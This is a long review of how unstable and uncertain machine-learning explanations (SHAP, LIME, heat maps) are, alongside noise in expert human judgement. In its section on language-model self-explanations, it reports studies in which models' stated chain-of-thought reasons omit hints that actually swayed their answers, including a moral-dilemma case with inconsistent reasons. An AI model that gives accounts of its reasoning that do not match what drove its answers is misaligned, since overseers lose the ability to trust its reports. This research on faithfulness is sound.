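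In Patel's study, the top three reasons typically stayed the same across reruns, which seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' results. The two probably differ because Patel's reruns changed which combinations of features SHAP sampled, while Hwang and colleagues drew new background records, which changed what each prediction was compared against. Patel also used one model and one dataset, in which the top few reasons may have differed clearly in importance.

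### Different methods, different reasons

Even a method that gave the same answer every time could disagree with another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on the same predictions, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. The other four use the model's internals to calculate gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change with a tiny change in each input. The researchers either ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference or used far more samples than recommended, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement they found.

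They measured, among other things, how many of the leading inputs two explanations share, and how many they put in the same position. The results varied with the kind of data:

- For a neural network predicting reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.
- For news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
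- For photographs divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which work on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Scores for shared inputs were higher on the reoffending data, partly because any two lists of the top five out of seven inputs must have at least three in common. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. This is a concern for medical scores with dozens of inputs, especially since most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues consulted had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

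Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that calling a model's explanations stable is meaningless without naming the method that produced them. They trained three neural networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, each with an AUROC above 0.99. For each network, they drew heat maps of the image regions that mattered at an early and a late stage of training, and measured how much the two maps overlapped (1 means completely). They included only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

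| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM heat maps | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. The evidence is narrower than the claim, since ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods and the study tested only two closely related ones. The networks also improved between the two stages, so some changes in the heat maps may correctly reflect changes in the networks. Still, the example shows that a manufacturer could report whichever method makes its product look more stable.

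One reply is that the methods answer different questions, so their disagreement is no cause for alarm. The sepsis example supports this, since both figures for fever are correct. A doctor who suspects that the thermometer is faulty needs the 0.50, which is the drop in risk if the fever alone disappears. A doctor who wants to know how the risk got from 0.10 to 0.70 needs fever's share, 0.35.

Elangovan and Ting accept part of this reply but say it strengthens their case, because results from one method then cannot support a general claim. They add that a hospital still has to decide which answer to act on. The reply works only if the screen shows what the number measures, and a bar labelled "fever" does not. It also doesn't justify different results from two runs of the same method with the same settings, which a doctor would expect to measure the same thing.

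### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to run the explanation several times and report the spread of the results, as Hwang and colleagues recommend. Other researchers have tried to do this with less computation, or to change what the explanation guarantees.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that attach a range to each input's weight, such as a 95% chance that it lies between 0.30 and 0.40. In an example about a criminal defendant, the ranges computed from 100 altered copies of the defendant's data overlapped so much that no input was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, sex was clearly the most important input. On average, the Bayesian versions gave explanations 53% more stable than those of the ordinary versions.

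Their method also estimates how many more copies a user needs:

*further copies = 4s² ÷ [π × (W ÷ z)²] − S*

Here S is the number of copies tried so far, s² is the average squared gap between the formula and the model on those copies, π is the copies' average weight, W is the width the user wants, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With S = 100, s² = 0.05 and π = 0.5, a width of 0.10 takes 54 more copies, and 0.05 takes 515 more. Halving the width quadruples the total number of copies needed.

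Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, also deal with variation from the training data. They build many models with the bootstrap, run SHAP on each, and score each input like this:

*score = share of runs in which the input gets any credit × (median credit)² ÷ standard deviation*

If white-cell count always gets credit, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, it scores 50. If heart rate gets credit in 80% of runs, with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 12, it scores only 9.6 despite its higher median. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, ten of them informative, RoSHAP's ranking put eight of the ten in its top 12. A single SHAP run gave no credit to the most informative one. But RoSHAP ranks the inputs for a modelling task as a whole, so the doctor cannot use it to find out why this patient scored 30%.

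In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) test whether the inputs listed in an explanation are enough to keep the prediction the same. They blank out all the other inputs, add a few back at random, and check whether the prediction changes. In one photograph, the regions that LIME picked out were enough for the model to recognize a sea turtle, but adding three more regions changed the answer to a coral reef. The *stability rate* is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. About 740 random trials are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many inputs the model has. A high rate does not mean that a second run of LIME would list the same regions, so this guarantee can supplement repeated runs but not replace them.

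### Stable explanations that are wrong

A program that always listed age first would be perfectly stable, but the doctor would learn nothing from it about the prediction. Real methods can also give the same wrong explanation on every run.

One cause is the form of the explanation. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of altered copies grows, the uncertainty about each weight shrinks to zero, but the gap between the formula and the model does not. When all four combinations count equally, the best formula for the sepsis model is 0.025 + 0.35 for fever + 0.25 for lactate. It is wrong by 0.075 for every combination, because a simple sum cannot show that the two signs together raise the risk by more than their separate effects added up. More copies would make the doctor surer of the 0.35 and the 0.25 but would not reduce this error, so Slack and colleagues report the size of the remaining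 gap separately.

A second cause is the attempt to remove randomness. Many users replace the random background with a few cluster averages, using a method called K-Means. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, the shares it produced were about three to eight times as far from the results of SHAP with all the training records as the shares from a random background were. With the decision tree, 89% of the top-three lists from K-Means differed clearly from the full-data list, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. SHAP with a different background makes a different comparison, so these results are wrong only for someone who wanted a comparison with all the borrowers. A cluster average may also match no real person. Patel avoided K-Means because it would have produced people with no occupation.

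The altered records can be unrealistic. Mixing one patient's lactate with another's blood pressure may create a combination that no living person has, and the model's behaviour on it reveals little about real patients. Patel cites work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but produces harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. Running SHAP and LIME again would not reveal the discrimination.

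### Explanations that a language model writes about itself

A large language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, either afterwards or in a *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. These explanations are usually plausible, meaning that they convince the reader. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness.

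In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning gives the hint as a factor. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how hints shift a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions them.

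Researchers disagree about what to conclude. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention the hint only to dismiss it, so *Lie to Me* (2026) counts a mention only if the reasoning depends on the hint. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the standard that an explanation should mention an added fact if and only if that fact changed the decision.

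Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because better models seldom fall for the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model judged, for example, whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two facts, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

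*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, so the explanations were informative. They also helped 2 to 4 points more than explanations of the same answers by models from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5. This small advantage suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons that an outside model lacks.

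Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Gains were lowest on such moral dilemmas (6%) and highest on diabetes predictions (43%). These models are now a generation or more old, and the tests covered only yes-or-no decisions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people make such predictions, but that how much they help depends on how researchers construct the similar cases.

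Medical studies mostly test explanations by removing the stated reasons and checking whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that models often reached the correct answer while citing reasons that had little effect on it. Removing a cited anatomical finding changed the answer in only 31.8% of cases, the highest rate among the reported categories, and symptoms had the lowest. Similar explanations from run to run did not guarantee that the cited reasons affected the answer.

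That 31.8% probably understates how many reasons the models used. Suppose a hospital treats for sepsis at any risk above 9%, and a patient has both fever and raised lactate. The risk would be 20% without the fever and 30% without the lactate, so removing either sign doesn't change the decision to treat. The test would count both signs as having no effect, although together they raise the risk from 10% to 70%. Measuring the change in the probability as well as in the final answer would avoid this mistake.

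No test of faithfulness has become standard. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because a model's answer can change from run to run and even asking for an explanation can affect it. Mayne and colleagues found that run-to-run changes accounted for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score in the two models they checked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on another. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness results, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish some, measure faithfulness differently. A hospital that wants to compare two language models on whether their stated reasons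 are true would have to run the tests itself.

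## Propagation studies: how uncertain data and models change explanations

In propagation studies, researchers change the input or the model by a known amount and measure how much the explanation changes. Explanations can be unreliable even when the program that produces them involves no randomness. Some versions of SHAP calculate each input's share of a prediction exactly, so they always give the same explanation for the same model and record, unlike the sampling versions of SHAP and LIME. But the explanation might have been different if a sensor had misread a patient's heart rate, or if the hospital had trained its model on another year's records.

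### The first-order rule

*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) adapts a standard rule for measurement errors to explanations. The earlier sepsis model with two signs shows how the rule works. Let fever (F) and lactate (L) each run from 0 for normal to 1 for clearly raised, and let the risk be 0.10 + 0.20F + 0.10L + 0.30FL, which gives the same four risks as before. Compared with a patient who has neither sign, fever's exact SHAP share is 0.20F + 0.15FL, and lactate's is 0.10L + 0.15FL. For a patient with both signs, the shares are 0.35 and 0.25.

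The rule needs to know how fast each share changes when one reading changes slightly. For this patient, the rates are:

| | Per unit of fever | Per unit of lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Fever's share | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Lactate's share | 0.15 | 0.25 |

This table is the *sensitivity matrix*, J. Suppose the thermometer is fairly accurate, with a typical error of 0.1, but the blood sample is hours old, so the lactate value has a typical error of 0.4. The variances are the squares, 0.01 and 0.16. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

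1. If the fever reading is off by *a* and the lactate reading by *b*, fever's share is off by about 0.35*a* + 0.15*b*.
2. Squaring this gives 0.35²*a*² + 0.15²*b*² plus a term containing *ab*. If the two errors are independent, the *ab* term averages to zero. The variance of fever's share is therefore 0.35² × 0.01 + 0.15² × 0.16, or 0.0048.
3. The same calculation gives 0.0102 for lactate's share. Multiplying the two shares' errors together and averaging gives their covariance, 0.0065, which is positive because the shares tend to be wrong in the same direction.

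In matrix form, all of this is one line:

*covariance of the explanation ≈ J × Σ × Jᵀ*

Here Σ contains the variances and covariances of the inputs, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. For uncertainty about the model, J instead contains the rates at which the shares change with the model's weights, and Σ describes the uncertainty in those weights.

Fever's share is 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and lactate's is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Three-quarters of the variance in fever's share comes from the old blood sample, because the model uses temperature and lactate together. A doctor who doubted the fever bar and took the temperature again would remove little of its uncertainty.

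The covariance also affects the ranking. If the errors follow a bell curve, lactate has about a 1% chance of overtaking fever as the main reason. Ignoring the covariance would put that chance at 21%.

The rule is approximate because it assumes the explanation changes linearly near the patient's values. The resulting error is small here but can be large for a neural network.

To compare methods, Chiaburu and colleagues reduce the covariance matrix to one number, the *mean uncertainty in the explanation*:

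*MUE = sum of the shares' variances ÷ (number of shares × sum of the squared shares)*

For this patient, it is 0.0150 ÷ (2 × 0.185), or 0.041. Dividing by the squared shares lets us compare methods that report on different scales. But the measure leaves out the covariances, so it cannot distinguish an unstable ranking from one in which all the shares rise and fall together.

### Three responses to noise

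Chiaburu and colleagues trained one small network to recognize handwritten digits and another to predict a car's fuel consumption from nine of the car's features. They tested five explanation methods that involve no random sampling. One of them, Occlusion, covers part of the input and records how the prediction changes. The other four (Saliency, Gradient × Input, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) use gradients.

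The researchers added random noise of ten different sizes, either to the input or to the weights in the network's last layer. For each size, they calculated the MUE twice, once from the explanations of many noisy copies and once from the rule. They found three patterns:

| Variation in the explanation | With noise in the input | With noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to the noise variance, as the rule predicts | Occlusion on both tasks; Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on cars | All five methods on both tasks |
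| Stays at zero when the noise is small | Saliency and Guided Backprop on cars | None |
| Stays equally high however small the noise | All four gradient methods on digits | None |

The zeros arise because the networks' units output zero below a switching point and rise in a straight line above it. The whole network is therefore made of straight pieces, and the gradient is constant within each one. Suppose that within one piece, the network predicts that a car loses 6 miles per gallon for each extra tonne. If the car might weigh either 1.2 or 1.5 tonnes, the prediction is uncertain by 1.8 miles per gallon, but Saliency gives 6 per tonne for both weights. A user who took the steady explanation as a sign that the prediction was certain would be misled.

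An explanation's stability under one kind of noise does not imply certainty about anything else. On the car data, Saliency explanations did not change with small input noise but did change with noise in the weights. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some popular methods gave similar explanations for a trained network and for one with random weights. Such explanations are stable because they depend little on what the network has learned.

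The plateau on the digits also seems to come from the switching points, since it disappeared when the researchers removed that type of unit. Some units may sit almost exactly at a switching point. If the slope is 0 on one side and 0.4 on the other, even tiny noise will give 0 about half the time and 0.4 the rest, so the spread doesn't shrink however small the noise gets. The first-order rule fails here because it assumes that small errors have small effects.

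Chiaburu and colleagues suggest comparing the rule's estimate with the one from noisy copies before showing anyone an uncertainty range. If the two disagree, the explanation method may be unreliable for that kind of noise. Their evidence is narrow because they tested two small networks and averaged results over ten examples per task. They also used noise that followed a bell curve, while errors in hospital records are often skewed or related to one another.

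### Missing values

Missing values are a more realistic source of input uncertainty than random noise. In the opening example, the software filled in the man's missing lactate with a typical value. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. An average input therefore has a SHAP value of zero, so lactate would not appear among the reasons for the score, although it is the biggest gap in the record.

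Golchian and Wright (2025) studied how filling in missing values affects explanations of a model as a whole in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*. They generated 1,000 artificial records from a known formula, deleted between 10% and 40% of the values, filled the gaps, trained models and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each input's importance. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and counted how often the interval contained the true value.

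Filling each gap once produced ranges that were too narrow and missed the right value too often, because the method treated a guess as a measurement. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and combines the results, usually came closest to 95%. All the methods became less reliable when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. The earlier example of lactate tests suggests that hospital data may well have this problem.

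Filling in missing data can distort a model's explanations with little loss of accuracy. In a test on 1,599 red wines with 40% of the values deleted, filling the gaps with averages raised the prediction error only from 0.41 to 0.48, but greatly understated the importance of alcohol, the main predictor of quality. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) likewise found that the choice of filling method affected Shapley values more as the share of missing data grew, and that the effects differed between datasets.

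### Models that agree on the answer but not on the reasons

Uncertainty about the model includes which type of model to use, and adding noise to the weights does not cover this. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets. Four of the models combined decision trees, and the fifth was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Thackshanaramana kept only the cases for which all five predicted the same class, about 68% on average, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in 93,510 pairs.

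In 35% of the pairs, the rank correlation was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. Two tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model and the logistic regression. A smaller comparison added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Pairs with substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
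| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural network and tree | 0.51 | 49% |
| Linear and neural network | 0.51 | 47% |

The gap between linear and tree models exists because linear models, like LIME's formula, cannot represent signs that matter more together than separately. In the sepsis example, fever's exact share is 0.35 for a patient who also has raised lactate and 0.20 for one who doesn't, but the linear formula gives 0.35 for both. Thackshanaramana argues that where such interactions exist, the gap will persist however much training data the models have.

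The disagreement can change the reasons people are given for decisions about them. For defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions in a tree model and age in the logistic regression. On census data, the two models predicted the same income class for 200 people but differed on at least one of the top three reasons for 99.5% of them. Sex was often among the top three reasons in the logistic regression but not in the tree model, so a fairness audit could reach opposite conclusions depending on the model.

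Thackshanaramana's central experiment found perfect agreement between tree models trained from different random seeds, but the seeds probably all produced the same model, because the study used the software's default settings, which involve no random sampling. The result is therefore weak evidence for the study's conclusion that training noise explained none of the gap between tree and linear models. The logistic regression was also less accurate on average (79% compared with 82% to 83%), and two models can predict the same class with quite different probabilities. With LIME, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

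*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that a difference in attributions does not prove that two models work differently inside. Two neural networks of the same type often have different attributions, so model type only partly accounts for the differences.

Thackshanaramana proposes a score for each person that averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The study tested these thresholds on the same datasets it used to derive them. A hospital would need several trained models to use the score.

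### Withholding or changing the explanation

Estimating a prediction's uncertainty first, and using it to decide whether to explain the prediction at all, takes less computation. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*) point out that LIME may need 5,000 runs of a model for one explanation, while an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from dropout needs about 50. If a program withholds explanations for the most uncertain half of the cases, the total computation falls to 50 ÷ 5,000 + 0.5, or 51% of what explaining every case would take.

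To test whether withholding also removes the worst explanations, the researchers added noise to the inputs and called a SHAP explanation stable if its feature ranking stayed close to the original. The share of explanations that were stable before withholding can be calculated from their published figures.

| Dataset | Stable, all cases | Stable, after withholding half | Stable explanations lost |
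|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| Bean varieties | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice varieties | 88% | 100% | 43% |

The method worked well on the beans and rice data, though it discarded many good explanations. It worked less well on the wine data, where people's subjective quality ratings made the labels noisy and the epistemic estimates separated the cases poorly. With a neural network and LIME, withholding some explanations on the wine data slightly reduced the average stability of the rest.

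Mikriukov and colleagues also found that removing the top-ranked inputs changed predictions more when uncertainty was low, and concluded that explanations were more faithful in those cases. However, a confident prediction can change more when any important input is removed, so the test may partly measure confidence.

Some models have no easily computed uncertainty estimate of their own, so the researchers used one from a random forest trained on the same data. They warn that this estimate may mislead where the two models differ. The threshold also needs to be set separately for each dataset.

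Withholding explanations leaves a doctor with no reasons for the patients about whom the model is least certain. The researchers' alternative is to use a more thorough explanation method for those patients, which can reduce sampling noise but not uncertainty that comes from the model itself.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use both kinds of uncertainty to choose what to show:

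- If epistemic uncertainty is high, the program withholds the explanation and reports that the model lacks relevant training data.
- If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a *counterfactual*, which is a similar case with a different outcome.
- If both are low, it shows a feature attribution.

The reasoning is that where outcomes are mixed, a patient with the opposite outcome is usually close by, while SHAP shares tend to change with small changes in the record. On ten small datasets, counterfactuals were closer when aleatoric uncertainty was higher, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.89 for the best of three uncertainty measures. But this measure is computed from the outcomes of neighbouring cases, and the counterfactual is the nearest training case with a different outcome, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions. With the entropy method, the correlations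 were weaker, and two of the ten had the opposite sign.

SHAP shares were also usually less stable when aleatoric uncertainty was higher. The study tested only the explanations' properties, not whether people made better decisions with them.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

A program can show which inputs make a prediction uncertain, instead of explaining the prediction itself. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 71-year-old man whom a screening model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. The paper's method gave the prediction an uncertainty of 0.92 and attributed 0.48 of it to the input "smoker". An oncologist said that a yes or no was not enough, and that doctors needed to know how much he smoked. An ordinary explanation of the prediction might also have put smoking first, but it would not have shown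 that the yes-or-no answer about smoking needed more detail.

The method uses a network that compresses the patient's record into a few numbers and makes its prediction from them. A second network tries to rebuild the record from the same numbers. A large error in rebuilding an input suggests that its value is unusual given the training data. The method multiplies each input's error by its importance to the prediction, then adds the products to get the uncertainty. For example, lactate with an error of 0.5 and an importance of 0.6 would contribute 0.30, while heart rate with an error of 0.6 and an importance of 0.1 would contribute 0.06.

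Bley and colleagues developed another approach, which explains each member of an ensemble and measures how much each input's contribution varies between members. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of it on wine quality and handwritten digits. They changed an input to an extreme value and checked whether it moved up the list of sources of uncertainty. On the wine data, it moved up with the gradient-based methods but down with SHAP and LIME. On the digits, the altered regions moved down with every method. A second test compared the methods' results with the first-order rule. Its results were almost unrelated to those of the first test, so a developer could choose whichever test favoured the product.

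Wang and colleagues also tested their method with only five medical experts, who each judged nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The experts then saw which parts of the image made the prediction uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones that had a high uncertainty score.

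Results were mixed for wrong predictions with a low uncertainty score. In four responses, experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. The study had no comparison group, so its results don't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of looking at the image a second time.

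## Studies of repeated judgement: how uncertain the experts are

The medical experts who judged the blood-cell images a second time might have changed their minds even without an explanation from the software. Experts are often uncertain before an AI advises them. Researchers measure this uncertainty by giving the same case to several experts, by giving it to one expert twice, or by asking experts how confident they are and comparing their ratings with the results.

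### Noise audits

The book *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularized comparing several experts' answers to the same case. It defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman describes a noise audit, in which an organization gives one realistic case to many employees who do the same job and measures how much their answers vary. Executives at an insurance company expected the underwriters, who set premiums, to differ by about 10%. The audit found a difference of about 55%, roughly the gap between premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 for the same customer.

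An invented example shows what such an audit can calculate. Two doctors estimate the sepsis risk of two patients.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Doctor B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Doctor B generally gives higher estimates. Each doctor's average is 10 points from the overall average of 40%, and this difference is *level noise*. If it were the only difference, B would be 20 points above A for both patients. In fact B is 40 points higher for one and level with A for the other, so each estimate is 10 points away from what the averages predict. This is *pattern noise*. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation oncology, gives the rule for combining them:

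*system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²*

Here the squared system noise is 100 + 100 = 200, so system noise is about 14 points. Calculating it does not require knowing the patients' true risks. If the true risks were 20% and 40%, the doctors' average estimate would be 10 points too high for each patient, a bias of 10 points. The average squared error would then be bias² + noise² = 100 + 200 = 300, with two-thirds of it from noise.

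Pattern noise includes *occasion noise*, the variation in one person's answers to the same case, for example because of fatigue. An audit can separate occasion noise from the rest of pattern noise only by showing people the same case more than once.

### One defendant, 232 sentences

Researchers have audited judges since at least 1974, when 50 US judges sentenced the same hypothetical offenders. Horan reports in *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* that the sentences for one bank robber ranged from 5 to 18 years. One objection is that a busy judge may not think hard about a short, invented case with no consequences.

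*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) compares the sentences that 232 candidates for judicial posts in Poland gave the same defendant in an exam. The candidates had six and a half hours to work from the same court file of more than 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At these rates, two candidates picked at random would choose the same type of punishment only about 39% of the time, and those who did often disagreed about its length or size. The candidates were all early in their careers, so differences in experience explain little of the spread. Sitting judges might agree more, or they might agree less because each has developed firmer habits.

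Real cases also suggest that expert judgements vary, though no two cases are identical. In *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, Copus and Hübert (2025) used machine learning to estimate that at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, could end differently depending only on which panel of judges hears them.

A much larger audit, *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026), analysed 239,521 ratings that biomedical experts gave to published papers. In its fullest model, differences between raters accounted for 61% of the variance, and differences between papers and journals for 7%. This evidence is weaker than the number of ratings suggests. At least three-quarters of the 193,128 papers had only one rating, although the result held when the analysis included only papers with two or more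 raters. The raters also chose which papers to rate and assigned the tags that the model used to describe each paper, and this check does not address those problems.

### Correcting agreement for chance

With yes-or-no answers, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two experts agree. It can be misleading, because two people who mostly say "benign" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

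*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

In this invented example, two pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue) each read two sets of 100 slides.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say cancer | 40 | 5 |
| Only one says cancer | 20 (10 each) | 20 (10 each) |
| Both say benign | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
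| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the second set, each pathologist says "cancer" for 15 slides. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "cancer" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of slides and "benign" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so they would agree on 74.5%. Kappa is then 0.055 ÷ 0.255, or 0.22. Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, two studies with different mixes of cases can report different kappas for equally consistent experts. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two people.

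### Eight pathologists and 792 skin lesions

When doctors suspect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, they remove the lesion and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists independently diagnosed 792 lesions from eight German hospitals. The pathologists had a median of 34 years' experience, and all saw the same digital slides and patient details.

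| Panel's diagnosis | Lesions | All eight agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 49% | 0.73 |
| Non-invasive melanoma | 73 | 14% | 0.43 |
| Nevus (a mole) | 373 | 64% | 0.74 |
| Other | 147 | 54% | 0.81 |
| All | 792 | 54% | 0.70 |

The panel disagreed most about early cancers. It reached no majority diagnosis for 33% of invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, compared with fewer than 4% of thicker ones. The panel could not order the extra tissue stains that pathologists often use for difficult cases, so disagreement in practice may be lower. At the hospital whose original diagnoses matched the panel's most often (94%), doctors routinely used such stains on suspicious lesions, and a second pathologist checked every melanoma diagnosis.

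### The same expert, twice

Experts also disagree with themselves when they judge the same case twice. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, report on courses in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1. Patients with 50% or more do better on the drug pembrolizumab than on chemotherapy, so the estimate affects treatment. On the second day, the pathologists scored 15 of the previous day's cases again under new labels. In 8.6% of the 4,441 repeat readings, the score moved to the other side of 50%. Changes were more likely because the courses deliberately included many cases near the cut-offs. However, the pathologists had just had the same training and some may have remembered the slides, which would reduce the number of changes.

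In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that each had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them so. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they did not. The changed decisions were concentrated on particular pairs, and most became "inconclusive". Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) later attributed differences between examiners to each one's implicit threshold for reaching a conclusion. Two examiners may see equally strong evidence, but one calls it a match and the other calls it inconclusive.

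Because the researchers had collected the prints themselves, they also knew the right answers. In the 2012 study, examiners repeated none of their four false matches but 30% of the errors where they had wrongly ruled out a match. A newer study of 156 examiners, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons* (2025), found that different examiners repeated none of the false matches but 15% of the wrong exclusions. A second examiner is therefore more likely to catch a false match than a wrong exclusion. One participant in the 2025 study made most of the false matches, so an average error rate is a poor guide to how often any one examiner errs.

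Surgeons may be less consistent. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes an older survey that asked surgeons about the same 19 hypothetical patients twice. For 12 of them, at least 20% of the answers were reversed the second time. The review found only 14 relevant studies, but it searched one database for "noise" or "random variability", so it would have missed much of the research that reports kappas.

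### Confidence and accuracy

Experts who know which of their answers are doubtful can ask for help with those. The dermatologists who first examined the German skin lesions rated their confidence in their own diagnoses from 1 to 5.

| Confidence | Lesions | Diagnosis matched the panel's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 14 | 29% |
| 2 | 59 | 47% |
| 3 | 327 | 59% |
| 4 | 253 | 75% |
| 5 (high) | 136 | 82% |

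They agreed with the panel more often when they were confident, but even their most confident diagnoses differed from the panel's 18% of the time. Confidence made less difference in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial lesions. In its hardest setting, doctors were right 48.7% of the time overall and 52.8% of the time when they felt confident.

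*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* defines the over–under index as average confidence minus average accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants diagnosed seven cases. On the easiest, 70% were right and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest, only 35% were right, but average confidence was still 6.3. If a rating of 6.3 means 63%, the index was about 0.02 for the easiest case and 0.28 for the hardest, so confidence was a much poorer guide to accuracy on the hardest case.

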